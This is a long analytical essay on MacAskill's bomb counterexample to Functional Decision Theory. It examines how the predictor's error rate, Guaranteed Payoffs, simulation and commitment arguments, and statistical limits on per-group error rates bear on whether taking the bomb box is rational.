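At an error rate of 1%, FDT recommends Left only to an agent who values her life at less than about $10,000. At one in 100,000, the two options have almost exactly the same expected cost for an agent who counts death as a loss of $10 million. At 10⁻²⁴, FDT recommends Left unless death costs more than $10²⁶, equivalent to ten billion billion lives at $10 million each. MacAskill's agent is the last person in the universe, so she may care about more than her own life, but it is hard to see how that could raise the loss to $10²⁶.

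The formula puts a price on death, which may seem wrong, but it depends only on how large a risk the agent would run to save $100, and most people run small risks for small savings. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of burning to death, but not to avoid a smaller one, counts this death as a loss of $10 million. FDT starts to recommend Left when the error rate falls to the largest risk of such a death that she would accept to save $100. She need not agree to certain death for $10 million, because FDT's calculation doesn't involve that trade.

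One of Heighn's opponents asked why anyone should put a finite value on their life, especially in this case. If death is infinitely bad, being a Left-taker has an infinite expected loss at any error rate above zero, so FDT seems to recommend Right. But every other option also carries some risk of death. An agent who pays the $100 might trip and die on her way out, so her expected loss is infinite too. The opponent's interlocutor replied that expected utility can't guide the choices of someone who values her life infinitely. She would need some other rule, such as comparing only the probabilities of death. That rule would require her to be a Right-taker, but also to pay everything she owned to avoid a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of death.

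A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* suspected that the case gets much of its force from combining a tiny probability with an enormous loss. Imagine a button that pays $100 but has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning the person who presses it to death. The commenter guessed that most people wouldn't touch it, although expected utility clearly favours pressing it, and this has nothing to do with FDT. The comparison isn't perfect, since someone about to press the button can't see that she will burn. (Whether seeing the bomb should change the agent's calculation is a separate question.)

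The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a fine of $1,000 and perhaps raising the error rate. FDT then recommends Left if the error rate is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A 99% predictor is accurate enough, since an agent facing it loses $10 on average by taking Left and $99 by taking Right. The case still tests whether an agent should accept the larger of two visible losses, because she sees a $1,000 fine in one box and a $100 charge on the other, and FDT still recommends taking the fine.

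### Why a 99% predictor is not enough

A 99% predictor gives an FDT agent an expected gain of $979,000 from one-boxing. In the bomb case, with the same predictor and death counted as a $10 million loss, the expected loss from taking Left is about a thousand times the loss from taking Right. The theory and the degree of dependence, 0.98, are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the stakes.

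In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer ends up $999,000 better off than a typical two-boxer if the predictor is right about her, and only $1,000 worse off if it is wrong. One-boxers do better on average even if the predictor is wrong nearly half the time.

In the bomb case, a Left-taker whom the predictor gets right is $100 better off than a typical Right-taker. One whom the predictor gets wrong is dead, while the typical Right-taker is alive and $100 poorer. She is risking her life to save $100, and can afford to lose only very rarely. The accuracy she needs, if errors are equally common for both kinds of agent, is

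D ÷ (D + 100).

The required accuracy is 99.999% if death is valued as a loss of $10 million. The threshold for the blackmail problem was lower, at 99.9%, because the threat was milder and the demand was larger.

The degree of dependence alone doesn't determine what FDT recommends in the bomb case. The two chances of finding a bomb carry different costs, so the agent needs to know both. The table shows three predictors that make different kinds of error, again counting death as a $10 million loss. The degree of dependence is now the probability that Left is empty if the agent's function returns "Left" on seeing a bomb, minus the probability that it is empty if the function returns "Right".

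| Wrong about Left-takers | Wrong about Right-takers | Degree of dependence | Expected cost for a Left-taker | Expected cost for a Right-taker | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | never | 99% | $100,000 | $100 | Right |
| never | 1% | 99% | $0 | $99 | Left |
| never | 99% | 1% | $0 | $1 | Left |

FDT recommends opposite boxes for the first two predictors, although the degree of dependence is 99% for both. The third predictor almost always predicts Left, and she is wrong about nearly everyone who takes Right. If equal numbers of people take Left and Right, she is right only 50.5% of the time. FDT still recommends Left, because she is never wrong about people who take Left and so never leaves a bomb for them.

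A prediction error kills a Left-taker but does not harm a Right-taker, who finds Left empty and takes it, saving $100. The agent therefore needs to know how often the predictor wrongly expects a Left-taker to take Right. The predictor's accuracy with people who would pay the $100, presumably most people, gives her no information about that rate.

### A billion agents a day

A commenter under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* tried to illustrate MacAskill's error rate by imagining two billion agents who each face the case every day. When a note predicts Right, half of them take Left and the other half take Right. Without such a note, they all take Left. The commenter estimated that agents in the half that takes Right would each pay more than $30,000 a year, that those in the other half would pay nothing, and that each half would suffer about one death every few trillion years.

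The payment figures are correct, since a Right-taker who pays $100 a day pays $36,500 a year. The figure for deaths among Left-takers is also about right. A billion Left-takers play about 365 billion games a year, so an error rate of 10⁻²⁴ gives an average of one death every 2.7 trillion years or so.

However, the bomb kills no Right-takers. The predictor errs about them just as rarely, but an error only means that Left was empty and they could have saved $100. The comment treats the two groups as equally safe, which makes the case for Left look slightly better than it is, because Left-takers accept an extremely small additional risk of death to save money. Together the billion Right-takers pay $36.5 trillion a year. Over 2.7 trillion years, that comes to about $10²⁶ for each death they avoid, which is the threshold from the formula.

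Another commenter replied that a third group would obviously do best, namely agents who take Left if there is no bomb and Right if there is one, and asked what the predictor would say about them. These agents are the Right-takers already in the example, who take Left whenever they find no note predicting Right. They pay $36,500 a year because the predictor shows each simulation the note and the bomb, and then correctly predicts Right. If she showed the simulations an empty box instead, these agents would pay nothing and would also be safe from her mistakes.

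Many more Left-takers would die if the predictor were less accurate. At an error rate of one in 100,000, about 10,000 would die on the first day and about 3.6 million in the first year. The Right-takers would pay about $10 million for each death they avoided. At an error rate of 1%, ten million Left-takers would die on the first day, and half of the billion Left-takers would be dead within ten weeks.

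All these figures for Left-takers assume that the stated error rate applies to them.

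## Whether the error rate still matters once the bomb is visible

If the stated error rate does apply to Left-takers, and the simulation saw the same bomb and note as the agent, being a Left-taker has a far better expected outcome than being a Right-taker. MacAskill's main objection is that this advantage, even if real, has no bearing on what the agent should do once she can see the bomb, because by then she knows the outcome of taking each box.

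### Guaranteed Payoffs

The objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* rests on a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It applies when an agent has no uncertainty about the state of the world or about the payoff of each act, and it tells her to choose the act with the highest payoff. MacAskill thinks every plausible decision theory must respect it, since someone without uncertainty has no need for expected utility. His argument then runs as follows:

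1. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of the payoffs should choose the act with the highest payoff.
2. The agent sees the bomb, and she knows that Left will burn her to death and that Right will cost her $100.
3. Losing $100 is better for her than burning to death.
4. She should therefore take Right.
5. FDT recommends Left, so FDT is wrong.

The predictor's error rate matters only at step 5, because FDT wouldn't recommend Left if the predictor made mistakes more often. Steps 1 to 4 would be just as strong if the rate were one in ten, or if nobody had made a prediction.

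One objection to step 2 is that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of what she observes. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. The numbers support his second answer. If she considers only the boxes in front of her and counts death as a $10 million loss, Right is better whenever the chance of a live bomb in Left is above one in 100,000, so she could suspect that the bomb was fake and still have good reason to pay for Right.

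FDT also compares a probability with one in 100,000, but it uses the chance that an agent who takes Left would find a bomb there, which is 10⁻²⁴. Once the agent sees a bomb in Left, the chance that there is one is close to 1. MacAskill and FDT's defenders disagree about which of these two probabilities the agent should use.

### The prior that defines the problem

Demski argues that FDT should maximize expected utility according to the prior, meaning the probabilities before the agent observes anything. By MacAskill's own description, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who takes Left will do better than one who takes Right. Demski compares MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who accepts a bet at those odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational because he now knows how the dice fell.

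He adds that a decision problem should always come with a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. We should judge agents by how they handle the whole construction. If MacAskill had said only that Left holds a bomb and Right costs $100, FDT would recommend Right. Adding the story about the predictor makes no difference to CDT or EDT, but it gives FDT a different problem, in which an agent who takes Left almost always finds no bomb there. For Demski, the error rate is therefore part of what defines the problem, and it determines how much weight the agent should give the case where she burns.

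MacAskill had seen this defence in draft and replied with an example. Suppose an agent's prior says she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has since tasted both and found she prefers hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility under her prior, yet she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the prior is for judging policies. The policy "eat whichever one I turn out to like" has higher expected utility under the prior than "eat avocado whatever I find out", so his standard also recommends hummus.

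This answers the sandwich example. Choosing the best policy in advance and choosing the best act after an observation give the same advice about sandwiches, because nobody filled them according to a prediction of the agent's choice. The two methods can disagree only when what she would do after an observation affects her chance of making it or what happens if she doesn't. But the example wasn't MacAskill's main reason for rejecting Demski's standard, and Demski's answer doesn't show that the agent should keep to the best policy when she can see that it will kill her.

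Vaniver compares the FDT agent to people who boarded a plane that crashed. It would be unfair to call them morons, because a crash was very unlikely when they chose the flight. Likewise, Vaniver says, MacAskill looks only at the one case in a trillion trillion where FDT does badly and ignores all the others, where it saves $100.

The gambler and the passengers chose before they knew the result, whereas MacAskill's agent can see the bomb and still has to choose. If a passenger at the gate knew that this plane would crash, the general safety of flying would give her no reason to board. A comparison from the 2026 debate has the same problem. In it, nobody should buy a $100 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of winning $1 million, even if the ticket will in fact win. Another commenter pointed out that the buyer doesn't know it will win, and that someone who did know should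 buy it.

Vaniver has a better example, in which the agent still has a choice after learning the result. A predictor offers her a bet on a fair coin. She gets $2 if she wins and owes $1 if she loses, but she can back out after losing. The predictor pays her winnings only if it predicted that she would pay after losing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who has lost should back out and keep her dollar. A good predictor foresees this and doesn't pay her when she wins, so she can't profit from a bet that is worth 50 cents on average to someone who pays when she loses.

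If the predictor is right with probability p about either kind of agent, being someone who pays is worth p − 0.5 dollars and being someone who backs out is worth 1 − p. FDT therefore recommends paying when p is above 75%. This is counterfactual mugging with a much smaller prize, and anyone who would refuse to pay there can refuse here too. But the bet shows that following Guaranteed Payoffs can lose money when the stakes are small and the probabilities are ordinary. Vaniver admits that going from considering what an act causes to considering everything connected with it needs some justification, and that the case for this hasn't been as compelling as Vaniver would like.

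### Promises and dispositions

Armstrong and others object that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying in Parfit's hitchhiker, since the agent is already safe in the city. One commenter asked whether anyone who followed the principle could make a credible promise. Another pointed to nuclear deterrence, where a country that has already been attacked may gain nothing by retaliating, but invites attack if its enemies know that it won't. A third described an innocent person who refuses to say whether she has committed a crime. Her silence does her some harm now, but because she stays silent even when innocent, silence wouldn't give her away if she were ever guilty.

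These examples count against the principle only for people who already think that paying, retaliating or staying silent is rational. MacAskill can deny that. He proposes global causal decision theory, which applies CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might evaluate. On this view, it can be best to be the sort of person who pays the driver, even though the best act in the city is to keep the money. The error rate helps determine which sort of person it is best to be, but not which of two open boxes to choose.

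Demski replied that global CDT can evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input. If changing that output would also change the prediction, global CDT rates "Left" as the best output for an agent who sees the bomb. Demski thinks the best decision procedure should lead to the best policy, and the best policy to the best act. He therefore thinks that distinguishing between these levels clarifies the argument for FDT but doesn't refute it. MacAskill can accept Demski's evaluation of the output and still deny that it settles which act is best. He would then have to say that an agent with the best output acts wrongly whenever she produces it, which is odd but not contradictory.

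The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended the same distinction in June 2026, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The blogger argues that a decision theory should identify which act is rational when an agent acts, and that it is a separate question which dispositions would benefit her. On this view, the rarity of the bomb case doesn't matter, because it is a mistake to recommend that someone burn herself to death for no benefit, however seldom the case occurs.

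The post also describes a case where the self-harming act isn't rare. A predictor finds everyone in a deep sleep and simulates each sleeper to learn whether she would cut off her own leg thirty years after waking. It wakes only those it expects to do so, and it is right 99.9% of the time. Thirty years later, one of those woken must decide whether to cut off her leg. Bentham's Bulldog says she has no reason to, since the chance that she woke up is already 100%.

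Write W for the value of waking and L for the cost of losing the leg. With a predictor of accuracy p, FDT recommends cutting off the leg when

p × (W − L) > (1 − p) × W.

If the predictor is 99.9% accurate, functional decision theory recommends the self-harming act unless losing the leg would cancel out about 99.9% or more of the value of waking. If the loss would cancel out only a tenth of that value, an accuracy of just over 52.6% is enough.

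This case is harder for FDT's defenders in one respect. They can say that a Left-taker almost never meets a bomb, but almost everyone who would cut off her leg wakes up and has to do it, so the comparison with a plane crash doesn't help them here. They have to rely on the argument they give for the hitchhiker, that the agent would probably not be there if she weren't going to pay. One commenter accepted this argument and said that cutting off the leg was correct, but was not sure of having the courage to do it.

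### Making the bad outcome unlikely

Another defence of FDT starts from Soares's slogan that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. A commenter on MacAskill's critique suggested changing "inconsistent" to "unlikely" to cover the bomb case. If the predictor were perfect, no one who takes Left could see a bomb there, because the predictor would have foreseen her choice and not placed one. Choosing Left would therefore make MacAskill's description of the case inconsistent. Because his predictor has an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, choosing Left only makes the situation he describes extremely unlikely.

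To convey how unlikely a Left-taker is to see a bomb, one participant in the 2026 debate imagined an agent who faces the case once a second for the age of the universe, about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ times. If that agent always took Left, it would have roughly a one in 2.3 million chance of ever seeing a bomb. The participant concluded that a record of the outcomes wouldn't show whether the bombs were live or duds.

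However, the change from "inconsistent" to "unlikely" weakens the argument. If the predictor is perfect, an FDT agent can say that no one who takes Left ever burns, so MacAskill is asking about a situation that can't arise for her. If the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion games, the situation can arise, and saying that it was unlikely doesn't answer MacAskill's question about what she should do when it does. FDT also takes unlikely outcomes into account, weighting how bad they are by their probability, and would recommend Right if death were bad enough. Soares's slogan therefore adds nothing to Demski's argument unless the error rate is exactly zero.

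People may also find the advice absurd partly because they misjudge such small probabilities. If most people wouldn't press the button that pays $100 at the same tiny risk of death, they are refusing a bet that CDT and EDT would accept, so our reluctance to be Left-takers is poor evidence against FDT. But a dislike of tiny risks can't explain why we think an agent should avoid a bomb she can see.

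The version with a $1,000 fine instead of a bomb and the case of the sleepers both avoid most of this bias. Someone who thinks the agent should pay $100 to avoid a visible fine, or should keep her leg, hasn't reached that view by misjudging a number as large as a trillion trillion.

### Whether the agent might be the simulation

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a forum post from August 2025, denies that the agent knows she will burn. The simulation saw everything relevant that she sees, so she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. If the simulated agent takes Left, the predictor leaves Left empty, so nobody burns and the real agent saves $100.

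The post illustrates this with a case called Identical Rooms. Omega tosses a fair coin and puts a sleeper in one of two identical rooms, depending on the result. She wakes with no memory of what happened and finds a box. If the coin landed heads, the box holds $10,000, and if tails, taking the box costs her $100. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what she should do if the coin landed tails is pointless, since she can't know that it did. The post criticizes MacAskill for asking this kind of question about the bomb. It concedes that the predictor might have made a mistake, but puts the probability at about zero.

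That figure is correct only if the agent might be the simulation. If the simulation has experiences too, an agent who takes Left and sees a bomb is almost certainly simulated, as in Armstrong's argument for Left, so the probability that the predictor has made a mistake, given what she sees, is almost zero. If only the real agent has experiences, that probability is 1, even though the error rate is still 10⁻²⁴, because a real agent who takes Left sees a bomb only when the predictor has made a mistake.

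A commenter under the 2025 post raised the case of a predictor who analyses the agent's brain without simulating her, where FDT would still seem to recommend Left. Another commenter replied that FDT doesn't require the agent to consider whether she is in a simulation. If so, the simulation argument can't be a general defence of FDT, because it applies only to predictors who simulate the agent, and FDT gives the same advice when the predictor doesn't.

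Bentham's Bulldog offers two answers to the argument. The first is to stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows she is real. Commenters objected that if the agent's choice depends on her belief that she is conscious, an accurate simulation must share that belief and will also conclude that it is real. Their objection explains how the prediction can remain accurate, but it gives a conscious agent no reason to doubt that she is conscious.

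The second answer is that a self-interested simulation would care about itself, not about saving someone else $100. Wei Dai had made a fuller version of this point in a comment on MacAskill's critique. Someone who cares only about herself could be either the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will burn her. Right is therefore at least as good for her in both cases and far better in one, whether the predictor errs once in a hundred games or once in a trillion trillion.

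Updateless decision theory can't represent these selfish values. Its utility function ranges over complete histories of the world, and a history doesn't indicate which of the people in it is the agent. The theory therefore forces her to care about her copies as much as herself. Wei Dai thinks this could be a defect in a theory for humans, who plausibly have such values, but not in one for AIs, which needn't have them.

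Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Wei Dai agreed, but imagined her answering that she had made no such commitment, so Right was now rational for her. Wei Dai didn't know how to answer her without showing that her values were mistaken.

The simulation argument doesn't necessarily help an agent who does care about the real person's $100. Suppose she follows CDT and considers only what her own choice would cause. If she expects to take Right, she has about an even chance of being real. Taking Left would then give her a 50% chance of saving the real agent $100 and a 50% chance of burning to death, so she should take Right. But if she expects to take Left, she is almost certainly the simulation and should take Left.

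Each expectation therefore supports itself, and she can't choose between them by considering that she might be simulated. To rule out Right, she has to treat her choice and the simulation's as a single decision, which is already a premise of FDT.

### Strategies and commitments

Two proposals from July 2026 try to make the advice easier to accept. One is a "pragmatic" version of FDT. An agent starts with CDT's recommendation, then looks for processes that match her own decision process, using ordinary means such as inspecting code, testing both processes on many inputs, or checking a predictor's record with randomized trials. She departs from CDT only if relying on a match has higher expected utility, after allowing for the chance that the match isn't real.

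The same proposal compares the bomb case to ransomware, where a criminal encrypts a company's data only after predicting that the company will pay. As in the blackmail problem, a company that would refuse is almost always safe, but once in a trillion trillion times the criminal misjudges it and it loses its data. Refusing is still a good strategy, and the error rate is how often it leads to this loss. Critics of FDT judge the choice by the unlucky case, while defenders judge it by the whole strategy, and the proposal doesn't claim that the word "rational" settles who is right.

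A commenter under the 2025 post also called the bomb case a form of blackmail. But most people resist blackmail partly because they don't want to reward extortion. MacAskill's predictor is dead and gains nothing from the $100, so the intuition that one should refuse blackmail may not carry over to the bomb.

The error rate also matters less in the pragmatic version than in FDT. Suppose the agent isn't sure that the prediction matches her decision process. If it doesn't, the bomb is there whatever her function returns, and Left will kill her. With death counted as a $10 million loss, she should take Left only if the chance that the match isn't real is below one in 100,000. The error rate of 10⁻²⁴ is how often a real match fails, which is a negligible part of her risk unless she is almost perfectly sure that the match is real.

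The other proposal comes from the essay that restated the case as Bomb*. It recasts FDT as a theory of commitment for readers who find FDT's usual claims absurd, though the essay's author prefers a different framing. The agent resolves, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Once she sees the bomb, she can agree with MacAskill that Right is the rational act and still take Left out of loyalty to her past self. In the essay, she weeps and rages at the predictor before doing so.

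Here the error rate matters when the agent works out what she would have committed to. She compares a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning with the near-certainty of having to clean up glitter, and concludes that she would have committed to Left. Seeing the bomb doesn't change that conclusion. This avoids a conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs, because the essay no longer claims that taking the bomb is rational, only that it was rational to become someone who would take it.

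Whether committing was rational depends on when the agent did it. A commitment can cause the predictor to leave Left empty only if she makes it before the prediction, and in both versions the predictor is long dead. The essay argues that hardly anyone needs to worry about this, since nobody has been predicting people closely enough before they commit, but the predictor may have done that here. If it foresaw a commitment she had not yet made, she needs FDT's idea of dependence to explain why making it was worthwhile. If she never made one, she is in the position of Wei Dai's selfish agent, and the essay gives her no reason to take Left, however rarely the predictor errs.

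## Why an average error rate does not bound the error in every case

All the arguments for taking Left, including the one from commitment, assume that someone who would take Left even after seeing a bomb there has only a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of seeing one. But *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* never specifies which agents or situations the failure rate covers.

The commenter who imagined two billion agents facing the bomb every day withdrew the example because of this gap and concluded that FDT doesn't recommend Left. If that is right, critics lose their best-known counterexample to FDT. However, only one of the two steps in the commenter's argument is sound.

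### Three readings of "failure rate"

Another participant asked why the commenter read the case this way, since it simply states the rate. The commenter replied that the statement could mean any of the following:

- **A measured rate.** Someone has tested the predictor on an immense number of cases and estimates that it would fail once in a trillion trillion cases drawn at random from that sample.
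- **A theoretical rate.** Someone has assumed a distribution of agent types and worked out how often the predictor would fail over it. The distribution may not include the agent's own way of deciding.
- **A uniform bound.** The chance of a wrong prediction is at most 10⁻²⁴ in every possible scenario.

From here the commenter argued as follows:

1. The uniform bound is impossible. If an agent finds a note predicting Right and takes Left, the predictor has got her wrong, so its success rate with such agents in this scenario is zero.
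2. A measured or theoretical rate says almost nothing about how often the predictor is wrong about agents who sometimes harm themselves.
3. FDT can recommend Left only if that error rate is below the ratio of the $100 to the loss from burning.
4. Nothing in the case justifies so low a figure, so FDT can't recommend Left.

### Certain to be wrong, but almost never there

Step 1 substitutes one probability for another. For example, a smoke alarm's failure rate is 100% among the fires in which it stayed silent, however good the alarm is, but a buyer wants to know how often it stays silent across all fires.

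The predictor is always wrong about a Left-taker who finds a note predicting Right. FDT instead uses the chance that a Left-taker finds such a note at all. If Left-takers play a trillion trillion games and the predictor gets one of them wrong, its error rate is 100% in the game with the bomb but 10⁻²⁴ over all the games, which is the figure FDT uses.

Any predictor that makes mistakes has an error rate of 100% on the set of cases it gets wrong. A uniform bound therefore makes sense only for classes that one can describe without knowing whether the prediction came true, such as all the games that Left-takers play. A bound of 10⁻²⁴ can hold for that class, since a prediction of "Left" always comes true for a Left-taker.

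The same commenter, writing under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, had a better argument against a bound that covers everyone. A predictor that always leaves an honest note can't also guarantee an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, because it would always fail with someone who read the note and did the opposite. That doesn't matter here, because the choice under FDT is between being a Left-taker and being a Right-taker, and a predictor can be right about both.

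MacAskill could therefore repair his case by adding one sentence saying that the error rate holds separately for people who take Left and people who take Right. FDT would then recommend Left at any ordinary value of life, and his objection would be as strong as before. The commenter allowed that someone might write a sounder scenario of a similar kind. Bomb*, the 2026 restatement of the case, comes close, but its error rate could still be an average over everyone who might see the bomb.

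### What an average implies for one type of agent

The commenter is right in step 2 that the error rate for one type of agent can be much higher than the average, but didn't work out how much higher. The calculation below is not from the forum debate, though statisticians have proved the same inequality for another purpose.

Suppose the agent's type makes up a share w of the sample. The average error rate is then

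average = w × (error rate for her type) + (1 − w) × (error rate for everyone else).

The last term can't be negative, so w times the error rate for her type is at most the average. Dividing by w gives

error rate for her type ≤ average ÷ w.

No tighter limit is possible without more information, because all the errors might have been made on her type. If her type's share of the sample is no larger than the average error rate, the limit is 100% or more, which rules nothing out. If her type isn't in the sample, the average places no limit on its error rate.

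*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves this inequality for methods that predict a range, such as a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. A doctor whose ranges are right for 95% of patients could be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as she is right often enough about older ones. An overall accuracy of 99.5% is enough to ensure that she is right at least 95% of the time in every group that makes up a tenth or more of her patients.

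In a milder version of the bomb case, Left holds a $1,000 fine. Suppose 100,000 people play and 1,000 of them take Left. The predictor expects everyone to take Right, so it is 99% accurate overall but wrong about every Left-taker. A Left-taker who applied the 1% error rate to herself would expect to lose $10 a game, but she would lose $1,000 every time, while Right-takers lose $100.

If every player takes either Left or Right, a predictor's 99% average accuracy alone justifies taking Left only if more than 10% of players take Left. At exactly 10%, the predictor could be wrong about as many as 10% of Left-takers, who would then lose an average of $100 a game, the same as Right-takers.

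The average is much more informative at MacAskill's error rate of 10⁻²⁴. If death counts as a loss of $10 million, FDT recommends Left when the error rate for Left-takers is below about 10⁻⁵. MacAskill's average guarantees a rate that low if Left-takers make up more than 10⁻¹⁹ of the sample. The table applies the inequality to several shares, assuming that the predictor is nearly always right about Right-takers.

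| Left-takers' share of the sample | Highest error rate they could have | Highest expected cost of being a Left-taker | Is the average enough for FDT to recommend Left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻²² | $10⁻¹⁵ | Yes |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10⁻¹⁴ | $10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | $100 | Break-even |
| 10⁻²² | 1% | $100,000 | No |
| 10⁻²⁴ or less | 100% | $10 million | No |

The commenter therefore underestimated what an average error rate can show. If the rate is an average over eight billion people, each counted equally, and only one of them is a Left-taker, her share of that average is still more than a billion times the minimum FDT needs to recommend Left. Even if the predictor made all its errors about her, it would be accurate enough.

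The bottom row shows how she could still go wrong by relying on the average. Suppose only one in a trillion trillion players takes Left, and the predictor writes "Right" for everyone, just as the other predictor always says "two-box". It is wrong once in a trillion trillion games, exactly the rate MacAskill gives, yet every player who takes Left would burn.

MacAskill says his predictor ran a simulation, which rules out a fixed guess. But we know this from his description of the method, not from the failure rate.

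The inequality applies to situations as well as to people. Suppose the sample consists of predictions about what people will order for lunch. The sample may include many Left-takers, but w is the share of cases in which a Left-taker faces a possible bomb, and no one ordering lunch does. Since w is zero, the predictor's accuracy on lunch orders does not limit its error rate in bomb cases.

### What statistics can guarantee for an individual

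Barber and colleagues explain why a good average can't be turned into a guarantee for each case without assuming something about the population. Some methods guarantee 95% accuracy on average, whatever the population is like. But earlier work by other statisticians had shown that a method can't guarantee 95% for each individual in the same way unless the ranges it gives are infinitely long on average. Without further assumptions, the method can't rule out that outcomes change abruptly at exactly a particular patient's combination of age, symptoms and family history.

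Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, one that holds for every group above a certain size. They prove that no method can do essentially better than the crude solution of raising overall accuracy until the inequality covers all such groups. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes these limits as fundamental, but cites a 2024 method that comes close to case-by-case guarantees by adding an assumption about how its errors are distributed.

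A good average can't by itself guarantee accuracy for someone whose exact circumstances have not come up before. This point carries over from the theorems to a choice between two boxes, although the theorems are about ranges for a measured quantity and don't directly prove anything about such a choice. They also don't show that a predictor must be unreliable for some people. An agent who knows that the predictor copied her brain neuron by neuron can use that as a further assumption and argue that the copy would behave as she does, even if no one like her was in the sample.

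### FDT needs a probability, not a guarantee

FDT's defenders can reply that step 3 sets the wrong standard. An agent following FDT maximizes expected utility, so she needs a probability that the predictor is wrong about her, not proof that its error rate stays below some limit. People take medicines and board planes without proof that their own risk is below some limit.

If she is unsure of the error rate for Left-takers, she can average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a million that the predictor always fails with Left-takers, and that otherwise its error rate with them is 10⁻²⁴. Her overall probability of finding a bomb if she is a Left-taker is then about one in a million. If she values avoiding death at $10 million, being a Left-taker has an expected cost of about $10, compared with about $100 for being a Right-taker. FDT therefore recommends Left, even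 though she has no uniform bound on the error rate.

Someone can sometimes use a predictor's average error rate as the probability that it will mispredict her. If she regards a set of cases that includes her own as exchangeable, meaning that her probabilities would stay the same however the cases were shuffled, she can treat her case as a random draw from the set. Suppose a 99% accurate predictor is always wrong about a certain 1% of people. Its average accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for any particular person, but someone with no idea whether she belongs to the 1% can reasonably put her chance of being mispredicted at 1%.

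This doesn't work so easily in FDT. To evaluate Left, the agent has to suppose that she is a Left-taker, even if she didn't know her type beforehand. Her game therefore has to be exchangeable with those of other Left-takers. A patient who knows she is 24 is in a similar position if she knows only the doctor's accuracy across patients of all ages.

Her readiness to take a visible bomb also gives her a reason to doubt that the average applies to her. A predictor might be right about nearly everyone because it models people as avoiding certain death, and that model would fail with her. But someone who strictly follows a written theory may be easier to predict than someone who acts on impulse. The second possibility doesn't fully offset the first, because the error rate can hardly be lower than 10⁻²⁴ but could be enormously higher. If she thinks there is even a 1% chance that the predictor always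 fails with Left-takers, being one has an expected cost of $100,000.

The agent in Robert Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem has better evidence than MacAskill's agent, who knows only the failure rate and that the predictor used a simulation. In Nozick (1969), *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, the predictor has often predicted the agent's own choices correctly and, as far as she knows, has never been wrong about them. It has also been right about other people in the same situation, "many of whom are similar to you".

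An agent can also be predictable without any record of predictions. One defender of FDT proposed a game with two transparent boxes. One holds $1, and the other holds $10 or nothing, depending on a prediction of what the opponent would do. The defender expected to predict this opponent correctly more than half the time, because the opponent had already explained at length online how he made such choices. If the predictor puts in the $10 only for people who would leave the $1 behind, FDT recommends leaving it when the prediction is right more than 52.6% of the time. Someone might reach that accuracy by reading the opponent's comments sensibly, but would not reach the 99.999% that the bomb case requires.

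The same defender argued that one can work out the best act assuming the predictor reasoned correctly about the agent, however likely or unlikely that is. This is true, and on that assumption being a Left-taker is better by $100. But if death counts as a loss of $10 million, a Left-taker risks 100,000 times what she saves, so she can't ignore the chance that the assumption is false.

### Which group the agent belongs to

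To choose a probability, the agent has to decide which other people's games are evidence about her own. She is a human being, a follower of FDT, a Left-taker and the last person in the universe, and the predictor's error rate may differ between these groups. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference class problem. The people in a narrower group are more like her, but there are fewer of them to provide data, and the narrowest group contains only her.

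She does not seem to avoid the problem by treating the probability as her own degree of belief instead of a fact about some group. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, rejects a similar proposal about medical evidence. A doctor who calls her probability a degree of belief must still decide which objective facts should constrain it, and that brings back the choice of group. Devanesan relies on the argument in Hájek (2007), *The reference class problem is your problem too*, that the reference class problem arises for every interpretation of probability.

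The reference class problem is less serious for someone who makes predictions about many people at once. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across many individual probabilities but can't solve it for a single individual. In the bomb case, a designer who chose policies for billions of agents could sort them into groups and correct the error rate for each group, but MacAskill's agent needs the probability of error in her own case, and there is nobody else left whose games she could observe.

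Like an FDT agent, an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem needs the error rate for people like her, just as anyone who buys life insurance needs the death rate for people like them. The choice of group often doesn't change the recommendation. If a Newcomb predictor is 60% accurate with one group and 99% with another, FDT recommends one-boxing in both, provided that the accuracy comes from dependence on the agent's decision. But the choice matters in the bomb case. If death counts as a $10 million loss, FDT recommends Left when the relevant group has an error rate of one in a million and Right when it has one in 10,000. Someone who takes Left could reasonably be unsure which group she belongs to.

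### How long a record would have to be

Suppose the agent does find a record of games played by people just like her. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n independent games is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. Any higher rate would make an error-free record less than 5% likely, so after n games without an error she can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. The number of error-free games she needs is therefore about 3 divided by the bound she wants.

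She would need about 3 × 10²⁴ games without an error to establish MacAskill's rate this way, which would take roughly 8 trillion years at a billion games a day. The participant who questioned the commenter's reading also said that a sample would have to be extremely large to reveal such a low rate.

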